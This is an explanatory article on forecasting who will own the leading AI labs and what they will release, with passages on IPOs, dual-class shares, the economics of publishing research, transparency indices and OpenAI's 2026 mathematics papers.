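# Forecasting who will own the leading AI labs and what they will release

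## What is being forecast when we ask who will own an AI lab and what it will release?

An AI lab is an organisation, or a division of one, that trains large general-purpose AI models. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Ownership forecasts estimate the probability of a change in who has a claim on a lab's profits or power over its decisions, as when a larger firm buys the lab or the lab sells shares on a stock exchange. Release forecasts estimate the probability of a change in what the lab lets outsiders read, download or use.

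Both the ownership of the leading AI labs and what they release have changed a good deal in ten years. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed the field in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. OpenAI, then new, had made openness part of its name. As of December 2026, outsiders can use the strongest models only through a service that the developer or a partner runs, and Anthropic, which makes one of those models, has just completed the largest initial public offering in history.

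### The labs and their owners

A leading lab is one whose best model is the strongest in the world or within a few months of it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap using scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each model with downloadable files, it finds the first day on which a publicly available rival without downloadable files had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, had 337, which an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, at 323, was 177 days behind. So Moonshot is a leading lab if "a few months" means three, and Amazon is a doubtful case. The method also leaves out models that labs have built but not released.

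Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong on any list of leading labs, but they have different kinds of owners. Anthropic is a listed company whose shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is still private, but it has filed confidential papers with the US securities regulator (Pejic, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, 2026) and hopes to list in 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). Google builds its Gemini models in-house, so investors can't buy shares in the lab without also investing in the search and advertising business. The same holds for Meta, which makes Llama, and for SpaceX, a rocket company that makes the Grok models and went public in June 2026.

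Which Chinese labs belong beside them depends on the measure. Moonshot is private, and its backers include Tencent, Meituan and China Mobile, according to The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows* (2026). It has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, which could come early in 2027, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*. DeepSeek is also private. Its founder's hedge fund financed it for years, and by July 2026 it was preparing a Shanghai listing, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, is already publicly traded, and China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) puts its market value at $66 billion.

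Of these labs, only OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek are private companies, and all three plan to go public. So for the next year or two, questions about ownership seem likely to be about when and on what terms they sell shares, at least as much as about whether a larger firm acquires one of them.

### What a lab can release

A lab can vary how open it is in several separate ways, each by degrees, though people often call a lab simply "open" or "closed". Bostrom called openness "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions", and pointed out that even the most open lab of 2017 could have been more open, for example by putting live webcams and microphones in its meeting rooms.

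Of the parts of a model that a lab can release, the weights cause the most argument. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The training run that produces them is expensive, but they can be copied with a download.

| What the lab releases | What an outsider gains | What can still stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The idea and the main results | The working model, and often the details needed to repeat the work |
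| Technical details, such as model size and training method | A basis for estimating costs or attempting a copy | The model itself |
| Code | Software to adapt and reuse | The weights |
| Training data | A way to check what the model learned from | The training method |
| Weights | A model to run, study and change on one's own machines | How the lab made it |
| Paid access | Use of the model, on the lab's terms | Nearly everything about how it works |

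Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, usually without the training data or the code that produced it. An open-source model comes with its code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild it. In a restricted release, a lab gives access only to selected users, for a time or indefinitely.

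Companies often blur the distinction between open-weight and open-source models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, when open-weight models without that disclosure were downloaded more than open-source ones for the first time. These figures count downloads rather than releases, so they reflect users' tastes as well as developers' choices. Still, a forecaster who writes "open source" to mean "open weights" is now describing a different and larger group of models.

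Releases also differ in what they permit users to do. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes completeness, meaning how many of the parts a developer has released, from openness, meaning how freely the licence lets others use them. Among older models, GPT-J came with a standard open-source licence that leaves users free to do as they like, while BLOOM's licence restricts some uses. An earlier scheme classed both as open, but White and colleagues count only GPT-J. Some developers go further and forbid customers to train new models on an existing model's output.

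A lab can also sell access to a model before it releases the weights. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It released them on 4 November, so the model was closed for twelve days before it became open-weight. A lab can't make an open-weight model closed again, because it can shut down its paid service but can't recall weights that others have copied. It can withhold the next model's weights, though, and most forecasts about openness concern the next model.

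A lab's publication policy is its set of rules on which research results staff may make public, when, and in what detail. Its release policy is the wider set of choices about papers, code, data, weights and access. The two can differ. A lab might publish careful papers about a model that outsiders can't download, or release a model's weights while saying little about how it trained them.

### Ownership and control

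Ownership is a claim on a company's profits and value, while control is the power to choose its board and decide its actions. In a company with one kind of share, whoever owns more of the company also has more control over it. Many technology companies have several kinds of share, so a person's control can differ from their ownership.

An invented lab, Alder, has 100 shares. A pension fund holds 80 class A shares, which carry one vote each. The founder holds 20 class B shares, which carry ten votes each and the same right to profits. If another firm bought Alder for $10 billion, the fund would collect $8 billion. But the founder has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, and so picks the board and, through it, decides whether Alder accepts the offer and whether it publishes its next model's weights. If class B shares turned into class A shares when sold, the founder could sell 10 of them and still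 win every vote by 100 to 90. If *f* is the founder's fraction of all shares, the founder has a majority of the votes whenever 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, which is when *f* is above one eleventh, or about 9%.

Real labs come close to this. SpaceX has class A shares with one vote and class B shares with ten, and Elon Musk controlled about 85% of the votes before the company listed, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, by a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). But they jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. When DeepSeek took outside money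 in June 2026, Tencent and the other commercial investors got no votes. A Chinese state fund got votes despite investing far less than Tencent, and the founder kept about 84% of control, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026).

Who will own DeepSeek is therefore a separate question from who will decide what it releases, and someone who looks only at the size of the investments will probably get the second one wrong.

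### What makes a statement a forecast

"OpenAI will probably go public soon" is hard to score because nobody can say when it has failed. A usable forecast has a probability, a date and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance (an illustrative figure) that OpenAI's shares will trade on a US stock exchange by 31 December 2027. The rules would have to cover awkward cases, such as OpenAI merging into a company that is already listed.

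Release forecasts need even more careful wording. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, titled a blog post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot.) The title gives an exact day but no probability, and people can argue over both "frontier" and "open source". On that day, Raschka put the best open-weight model three months behind the frontier. Yet Willison notes that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only one Anthropic model, at 58. Depending on how strictly they read the terms, a judge could rule that the event happened a month early, when Moonshot posted the weights, or that it never happened.

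Even a numerical threshold may leave a forecasting question ambiguous, because the index behind it can change. In November the same Kimi model scored 47 on the same index, and the leader scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its methods in the meantime. Anyone who asked in October whether an open-weight model would score 50 by the end of the year needed to specify which version of the index counted.

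Forecasters usually start estimating a probability from a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. Suppose the question is whether OpenAI, if it goes public, will have more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg cites figures compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 (48%) had more than one class. The share was 41% among all companies that went public that year, and about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. The base rate therefore ranges from 10% to 48%, depending on which cases count as similar. Recent technology companies look like the best match, and both SpaceX and Anthropic used several classes, so a first estimate somewhat above one half seems fair, though two labs are too few to justify going much higher.

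Once the date has passed, a forecaster can compute a Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 20% chance to a takeover that never happens scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If the takeover does happen, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

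Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster cannot change the second term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 20%, the expected score is 0.16 for a forecaster who says 20% and 0.1825 for one who says 5% to sound decisive. A gap that small takes many forecasts to show up, so a single score is weak evidence of skill. Scores from different sets of questions also cannot be compared, because a person who gives 2% to fifty events that nobody expects will get an excellent score while showing very little skill.

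Several groups have practical uses for such numbers. In Washington, much of the argument about AI depends on how far American labs lead Chinese ones and whether that lead leaves room to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people there how large a lead would be enough and found no one with a clear answer. Whatever the right figure, a lab that publishes its weights lets everyone else catch up at once, so a government that wants a say has to act beforehand. Researchers choosing an employer care because published work builds their reputation, as Bostrom observed, and because the rules on publishing may change after they have signed. People who plan safety research from outside the labs are perhaps the most affected, since much research on a model's internals is impossible without its weights. A group starting a two-year project on an open-weight model can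 count on an open successor if the chance of one is 90%, but at 40% it would do well to negotiate access to a closed model before hiring anyone.

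## Why would a company publish its research, and when does it stop?

In 2017 the big technology companies were publishing much of their AI research, which let rivals use for free what the companies had paid to discover. Economists call this benefit to rivals a spillover. According to a long tradition in economics, which Bostrom traces back to Joseph Schumpeter, firms invest in new ideas because they expect to be the only ones profiting from them for a while. On that view, a profit-seeking lab should keep its findings to itself, so the companies that published presumably got something in return.

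### What a lab gains by publishing

Publishing probably helps an AI lab most in hiring. Researchers want to publish partly to show peers and other employers what they can do, which Bostrom calls a skill-signalling motive. He expected it to be strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from a reputation and whom every lab wants to recruit. A lab that wants to hire them therefore has a reason to avoid secrecy, though it can still patent what it publishes and charge others for using it.

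*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) describes two bargains that scientists strike with companies. Some give up the choice of what to work on in exchange for higher wages, and others take a pay cut to keep the right to publish. If scientists will trade salary for the right to publish, a lab can also pay them more to give it up.

A lab may also own a complement, a product that sells better when another product is cheap. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach ore it could not reach before. The company profits from its own ore even if every other mining company copies the technique. Similarly, a cloud company that publishes a cheaper way to run AI models may rent out more computers. Some labs give away a model's weights for much the same reason.

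Bostrom also lists absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to understand and use other people's research. Firms build it by doing original research, because people who work on a problem can follow what others are doing about it. This seems a better reason to do research than to publish it, since a lab could learn from its experiments without telling anyone. Publishing helps here only if outsiders respond with corrections and ideas that the lab would not otherwise hear.

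A company that publishes an idea may still have the market to itself for a while, because copying the idea takes time and effort. This head start reduces what the company loses by publishing, but it isn't a gain from publishing, since keeping the idea secret would give the company at least as long a lead.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) adds some smaller motives from research on other industries. Papers can impress investors and customers, and publishing an idea can stop a competitor from patenting it.

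### What happened in older industries

The best measurements of this trade-off come from companies that mostly had nothing to do with AI. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, start from a model of two competing firms, only one of which does research. That firm first decides how much research *r* to do. Both firms then choose how much to innovate, *d*₀ for the researching firm and *d*₁ for its rival, and finally they compete for customers. The researching firm's profit is

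*v* = Π(*d*₀, *d*₁) − φ(*r*)*d*₀ − γ*r*

Π is what the firm earns in the market, which falls as the rival innovates more. φ(*r*) is the cost of each unit of the firm's innovation, which falls as it does more research, and γ is the price of a unit of research. The firm's research also makes innovation cheaper for the rival. The firm should therefore add research until the saving on its own innovation from one more unit just covers the price of that unit plus the profit lost to a stronger rival.

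When firms react to each other, the model doesn't determine whether a firm will do more or less research as its rival learns more from that research. The firm might do less because its research helps the rival. But the rival's progress might also push the firm to innovate harder, which would make research worth more to it. Arora and colleagues therefore turned to data.

"Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research" covers about 800,000 scientific papers and 1.3 million patents from 3,807 American manufacturers listed on the stock market between 1980 and 2015. Patents cite scientific papers, so the citations show whether a firm's own inventors used its research or a competitor's did. A firm loses little when a company in another line of business uses its research, so the paper weights each outside citation by how much the two firms' product lines overlap. Among firms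 whose papers drew any citations, this weighting cuts the average number of outside citations from 8.6 a year to 3.1, which means that much of the outside use of a company's research is by firms that don't compete with it.

When a field is promising, firms tend to do more research in it and their rivals tend to use more of that research, which can hide the harm from spillovers. To correct for this, Arora and colleagues used research tax credits, which lead rivals to patent more for reasons unrelated to how promising the science is. With this correction, a 10% rise in rivals' citations of a firm's papers goes with about 1.4% fewer papers from that firm, roughly double the uncorrected figure. A 10% rise in the firm's citations of its own papers goes with 0.8% to 0.9% more papers.

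For an average firm, whose product overlap with rivals is 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical product lines, each extra citation by a rival is associated with 0.21 fewer papers a year, and each extra citation by its own inventors with 0.33 more. It therefore takes about 0.64 internal citations to offset one by a rival. By the same calculation, at an overlap of 1, a rival's citation is associated with 0.73 fewer papers and takes 2.2 internal citations to offset. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell chatbots and coding tools, are much closer to that case than to the average manufacturer.

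Stock market values fit the same pattern. A firm was worth more when its own patents cited its papers and less when rivals' patents did. This suggests that papers don't work mainly as advertising, since rivals' citations should then have raised the firm's value by confirming that its science was good.

Companies also made more use of their rivals' research. In 1990 their patents cited their own firm's research about as often as rivals', but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite rivals', according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Arora and colleagues estimate that such changes could explain up to 40% of the fall in corporate publishing since 1980. This looks too high, because they multiply their estimates by increases of 350% in rivals' use and 150% in own use, a shortcut that works only for small changes. Compounding the same estimates gives about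 20% fewer papers from rivals' use and 8% more from own use, for a net fall of about 13%. Papers per dollar of sales fell by about 60% over the period, so most of the decline must have other causes.

Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation, and their sample ends before large language models existed. Their results are also hard to apply to AI because they measure how much research a firm does by counting its papers, on the grounds that corporate scientists usually publish what they find. In their model, a firm that fears spillovers can respond only by doing less research, but an AI lab can also do the research and keep it secret.

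A lab has the most reason to withhold a result that is valuable both to itself and to its rivals. The results a company most wants seem to be the ones that would also help its rivals most, since papers cited by a firm's own patents received 1.1 outside citations on average, against 0.1 for other papers. An old industrial firm in that position might have closed its research laboratory, as DuPont did in 2016. A leading AI lab can't do without new research, so it has more reason to continue its research but stop publishing it.

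### Publish or withhold

We can write the decision about a single result as an inequality. A lab that cares only about money should publish if

*H* + *C* > *p* × *L*

where *H* is the gain in hiring, *C* is the gain in sales of complements, *p* is the chance that a rival uses the result because the lab published it, and *L* is the value of the lead the lab then loses. Absorptive capacity adds a little to the left side if outsiders' responses are useful. A natural head start makes *L* smaller.

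Anthropic's accounts show how fast the revenue put at risk by publishing can grow. Financial Express gives the company's yearly revenue from the prospectus, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives the figure for the third quarter of 2026. To keep the sums easy, we can assume that publishing one important paper puts 10% of a quarter's revenue at risk, such as through a 50% chance that a rival uses the result and takes a fifth of the quarter's sales. Nobody has measured the actual percentage.

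| Period | Revenue in an average quarter | Expected cost of the paper at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 2024 | $97 million | $10 million |
| 2025 | $1.15 billion | $115 million |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $1.7 billion |

Very few papers can matter that much. If the right figure is 0.1%, the cost rises from about $10,000 to $17 million. In both cases it grows about 1,650-fold in three years, and this growth matters more for forecasting than the level. A lab with the same managers and beliefs about science could publish a paper in 2023 and sensibly withhold a similar one in 2026.

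Revenue overstates how much a lab loses when customers leave, because its spending on computing also falls. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. A more serious problem is that the left side of the inequality also grows. A bigger lab hires more people, and a brilliant researcher is worth more to a company with $17 billion of quarterly sales than to one with $10 million. If *H* had also grown 1,650-fold, the comparison between the two sides would be the same as before.

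It probably grew much less, because a lab can pay researchers to give up publishing. Suppose they accept $300,000 a year less (another invented number) at a lab that lets them publish. With 100 researchers, the lab saves $30 million a year, nearly three quarters of Anthropic's revenue in 2023. With 1,000 researchers, it saves $300 million, less than two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A young lab could offer the freedom to publish in place of money it hadn't earned, but a rich lab can offer the money, at least to researchers who will take it.

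A lab also has to estimate *p* and *L* before it publishes, and its estimates can be badly wrong. Yue describes a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Google wanted the technique partly so that models could run on phones. The paper had more than 14,000 citations by May 2023. Distillation also lets a competitor train its own model on a closed model's answers. In early 2025 there were reports that DeepSeek had done this with an OpenAI model, though Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that he couldn't say whether the reports were accurate. It's hard to see how Google could have included that risk in its estimates ten years earlier.

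### When the balance tips

Other things equal, then, labs should become more closed as their revenue grows. The inequality has some further implications that a forecaster can check.

Closer competition should also lead to more secrecy, since it raises both the chance that a rival can use a result and the damage if it does. Arora and colleagues quote Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, who compares xerography with high-temperature superconductivity. Chester Carlson invented xerography, the process behind photocopiers, in 1937. So few others were interested that when Xerox brought it to market in 1950, it could patent a range of related techniques almost unopposed. But when two IBM scientists announced high-temperature superconductivity in 1987, groups at several other institutions made important further discoveries within weeks. A lab that publishes a better training method today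 also has several well-funded competitors ready to try it.

The more bargaining power researchers have, the more open their lab should be, and that power depends on what other labs offer. If every other leading lab allows publication, the first to forbid it will lose people. Once most labs have restricted it, unhappy researchers have fewer places to go, so the next lab risks less by doing the same. Restrictions may therefore spread slowly at first and then quickly. One rich lab that stays open could slow this spread, because researchers elsewhere could credibly threaten to leave for it.

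Labs will probably first stop publishing results that cost a lot to find but are easy to copy. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Amodei described such results as "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*). A rival that reads those lines can try them the same day. A finding that is useful only to someone with a huge private dataset is much safer to publish. Labs can also make their products harder to copy. Amodei told ChinaTalk that some companies hide the reasoning their models write out before answering, which makes distillation harder.

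A lab loses nothing by sharing some kinds of research. Amodei said at the same event that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, had no commercial value for the first four years that Anthropic worked on it, and that the company published all of that research (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He also told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. If a lab is better off when its rivals' models are safer, then *L* is negative and the lab should publish even if doing so doesn't help it hire.

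Amodei says Anthropic publishes its interpretability research because understanding models is a public good. But a lab that cared only about recruitment would have published this work too, so we can't tell from the record so far which motive was decisive. In 2025, he thought commercial uses were just beginning to emerge. If interpretability becomes a real source of revenue and Anthropic still publishes all its research on it, the public-good explanation will look much stronger.

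### If ideas leak anyway

*If Research Is Truly Useful, Why Not Keep It Secret?* (2026), an essay on a commentator's blog, argues that labs mostly can't keep research methods secret, because competitors will rediscover a new model design, or work it out from the product, within weeks or months. A lab therefore gains little by withholding a paper, and it loses researchers who want to publish. Bostrom likewise counted the movement of staff and interns among the main ways that ideas spread. Secrecy can even cause a leak, if a frustrated researcher takes the idea to a competitor. A departing employee can also remember a secret that fits in a few lines of code, so the results that labs most want to protect may be the hardest to keep secret.

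The objection seems right about how long secrets last, but it doesn't show that they are worthless. The calculations for Anthropic counted only part of one quarter's revenue, so they already allowed for rivals catching up within about three months. Three months is a long time in this market. At the start of December 2026, Moonshot's best model was only 93 days behind the closed models, so a method that saved Moonshot that much time would have closed the gap.

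Anthropic's revenue in 2026 gives some idea of what a temporary disadvantage might cost. It rose by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a temporary decline in the quality of its models relative to competitors'. He also mentions customers' worries about data retention and a possible summer lull, and growth of 144% a quarter could not have lasted long anyway, so we can't tell how much the models mattered. But each ten percentage points of growth was worth about $1.2 billion in the third quarter alone. A lab can therefore find a few months of secrecy worthwhile even if it doesn't believe that secrecy lasts for years or usually works.

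If secrets do expire, delaying a paper makes more sense than withholding it for good. Once rivals have the idea, *L* is close to zero, and the lab can publish and still get some of the hiring benefit. Google DeepMind's embargo on some of its papers is a policy of this kind. But a researcher who waits six months may lose credit for the idea to someone who publishes it first.

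## How much less do AI labs publish than they used to?

OpenAI's founders wrote in their December 2015 announcement of the lab that they would encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. For a while the change was small. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model for some months in 2019, but its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and listed the sources of its training text.

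The March 2023 report on GPT-4 had none of this. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Top AI Shops Fail Transparency Test*, OpenAI withheld the model's size and design, the hardware and amount of computing used, how it assembled the training data, and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time.

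The GPT-4 report is about 100 pages long, and most of it covers what the model could do and how OpenAI tested it for risks. In a count of papers, it and the GPT-3 paper each count as one, so it helps to measure how much labs reveal about each model separately from how many papers they publish.

### What labs reveal about their models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the broadest figures on the release of technical details, using a list of notable models from the research group Epoch AI. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only 4 had open-source training code. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as were released without their code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, training dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models.

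Statistics about the field have become worse because labs publish less. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably because the labs with the biggest models no longer report theirs. Epoch AI can still estimate the computing used in training, for instance from a lab's hardware, and those estimates have kept rising.

The figures on training code probably exaggerate how much any one lab has changed. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, and companies now make nearly all of them. Of the 95 models, 87 came from industry alone and one came from a university alone. Universities have less to lose by sharing code, so some of the shift since 2020 may reflect a change in who builds notable models.

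A better way to see change within a company is to ask it the same questions every year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. Companies get a point for each of 100 indicators on which they disclose enough. The indicators cover training data, computing, tests of the model, usage policies and effects on society. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

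| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |

The 17-point fall from 2024 to 2025 overstates the decline. Nine companies have scores for both years, and their average fell by only six points, from 55 to 49. Most of the rest of the drop came from scoring a different set of companies. The four newcomers averaged under 22, and several companies from the 2024 edition, including its top scorer, are missing from 2025.

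Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also raised the bar for several indicators and added new ones, so some companies may have lost points without disclosing any less. A new procedure had also raised the 2024 scores. In 2023 the researchers looked only for public information, but in 2024 they asked companies to fill in reports, and the companies revealed new facts on 16.6 indicators on average.

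The average score for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI was 38 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Because the method changed, these averages don't show whether the five companies became more or less transparent over the two years. OpenAI and Meta do seem to have become less transparent relative to the others, since they had the two highest scores in 2023 among the six companies that appear in every edition, and the two lowest in 2025.

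Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

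IBM, which scored 95, shows that a company can sell AI models and still explain in detail how it makes them. It even gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. But IBM isn't a leading lab, so rivals have less to gain from copying it. And its customers are businesses, which may want to know what they are buying.

### How many papers they publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It splits each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. On this measure, Google DeepMind published 969 papers, Microsoft 369, OpenAI and Meta 64 each, and Anthropic 62. The figure for Meta is probably too low, because the study did not collect papers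 from Meta's website.

Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues suggest that it may have been withholding papers for competitive reasons, and that it had also changed from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini. However, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no chatbot to protect, also published noticeably less in 2024. The data may therefore exaggerate the drop, for example if the database was slow to add recent papers. DeepMind's output fell more than the universities' did, and only the difference is evidence that its policy changed.

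The choice of database can matter even more. Strauss and colleagues started from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, which contained no Anthropic papers because Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website. They added papers and research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites by hand, but left out system cards, the documents that labs issue with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Labs now report much of their testing in system cards, so a lab that moved its results there from papers would seem to be publishing less.

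### Is safety research different?

Labs should have more incentive to publish safety research than research that makes models more capable, since a lab may benefit when its rivals' models are safer. The counts fit this idea only loosely. In Strauss and colleagues' data, about 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities' papers. Company papers on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and on testing increased especially fast.

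Companies published much less about what happens once people use their products. Universities wrote 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but about six times as many on medical uses and on misinformation. Only six company papers concerned behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues argue that labs have commercial reasons to avoid these subjects, because a study of harm to users might put off customers or help someone suing the company.

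Commercial pressure probably explains some of this gap, but universities also have medical schools and departments that study propaganda, so they would write more on those topics anyway. The topic counts are also rough, because they rely on keywords in titles and abstracts. They can't be used to tell whether a lab never studied a problem or studied it and kept the results private.

Some people who have worked at the labs say the labs keep safety results private. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, collects several of their accounts. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risks, such as human extinction. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, recalled resistance to publishing work that drew attention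 to such risks. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer arrangement, in which teams weigh a paper's value against the effort of writing it.

French-Owen and Gao could both be right. The work French-Owen saw mostly concerned practical matters such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to trick a model with hidden instructions. Strauss and colleagues found few company papers on similar subjects. If labs do hold back safety research, it may mainly be research on their current products.

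The essay also gives reasons a lab might keep a safety method to itself. Business customers pay for reliability, so a lab could profit from being the only one with a good method. It could also gain if governments later required something that only it knew how to do. And if the method costs too much to use, publishing it would invite people to ask why the lab doesn't use it. There is a precedent in the self-driving car industry, where people interviewed for a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues described safety knowledge as a competitive edge and were reluctant to share crash data.

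Labs also have innocent reasons not to publish, which according to the essay probably account for most unpublished safety work. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team may not have. Much safety work is engineering that isn't novel enough for a journal, and publishing some results would help people misuse a model or make rival models more capable. The accounts come from a handful of people, some anonymous, so they show that labs withhold some safety research but not how much.

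By November 2026, METR, an outside nonprofit that assesses AI risks, had seen some of what Anthropic keeps private. It investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was made public, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the process down, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

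### OpenAI's mathematics papers

OpenAI published a great deal in the second half of 2026, which suggests that labs have not simply stopped publishing. In August it released results on ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, each with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Some mathematicians were unhappy with how OpenAI presented the work, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. OpenAI also kept the model's original reasoning private and released a reconstruction that the model wrote afterwards.

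On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind such work (Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). OpenAI estimated the computing at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for an average result, and said it had posed about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for each published family. But it did not publish the prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the families (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

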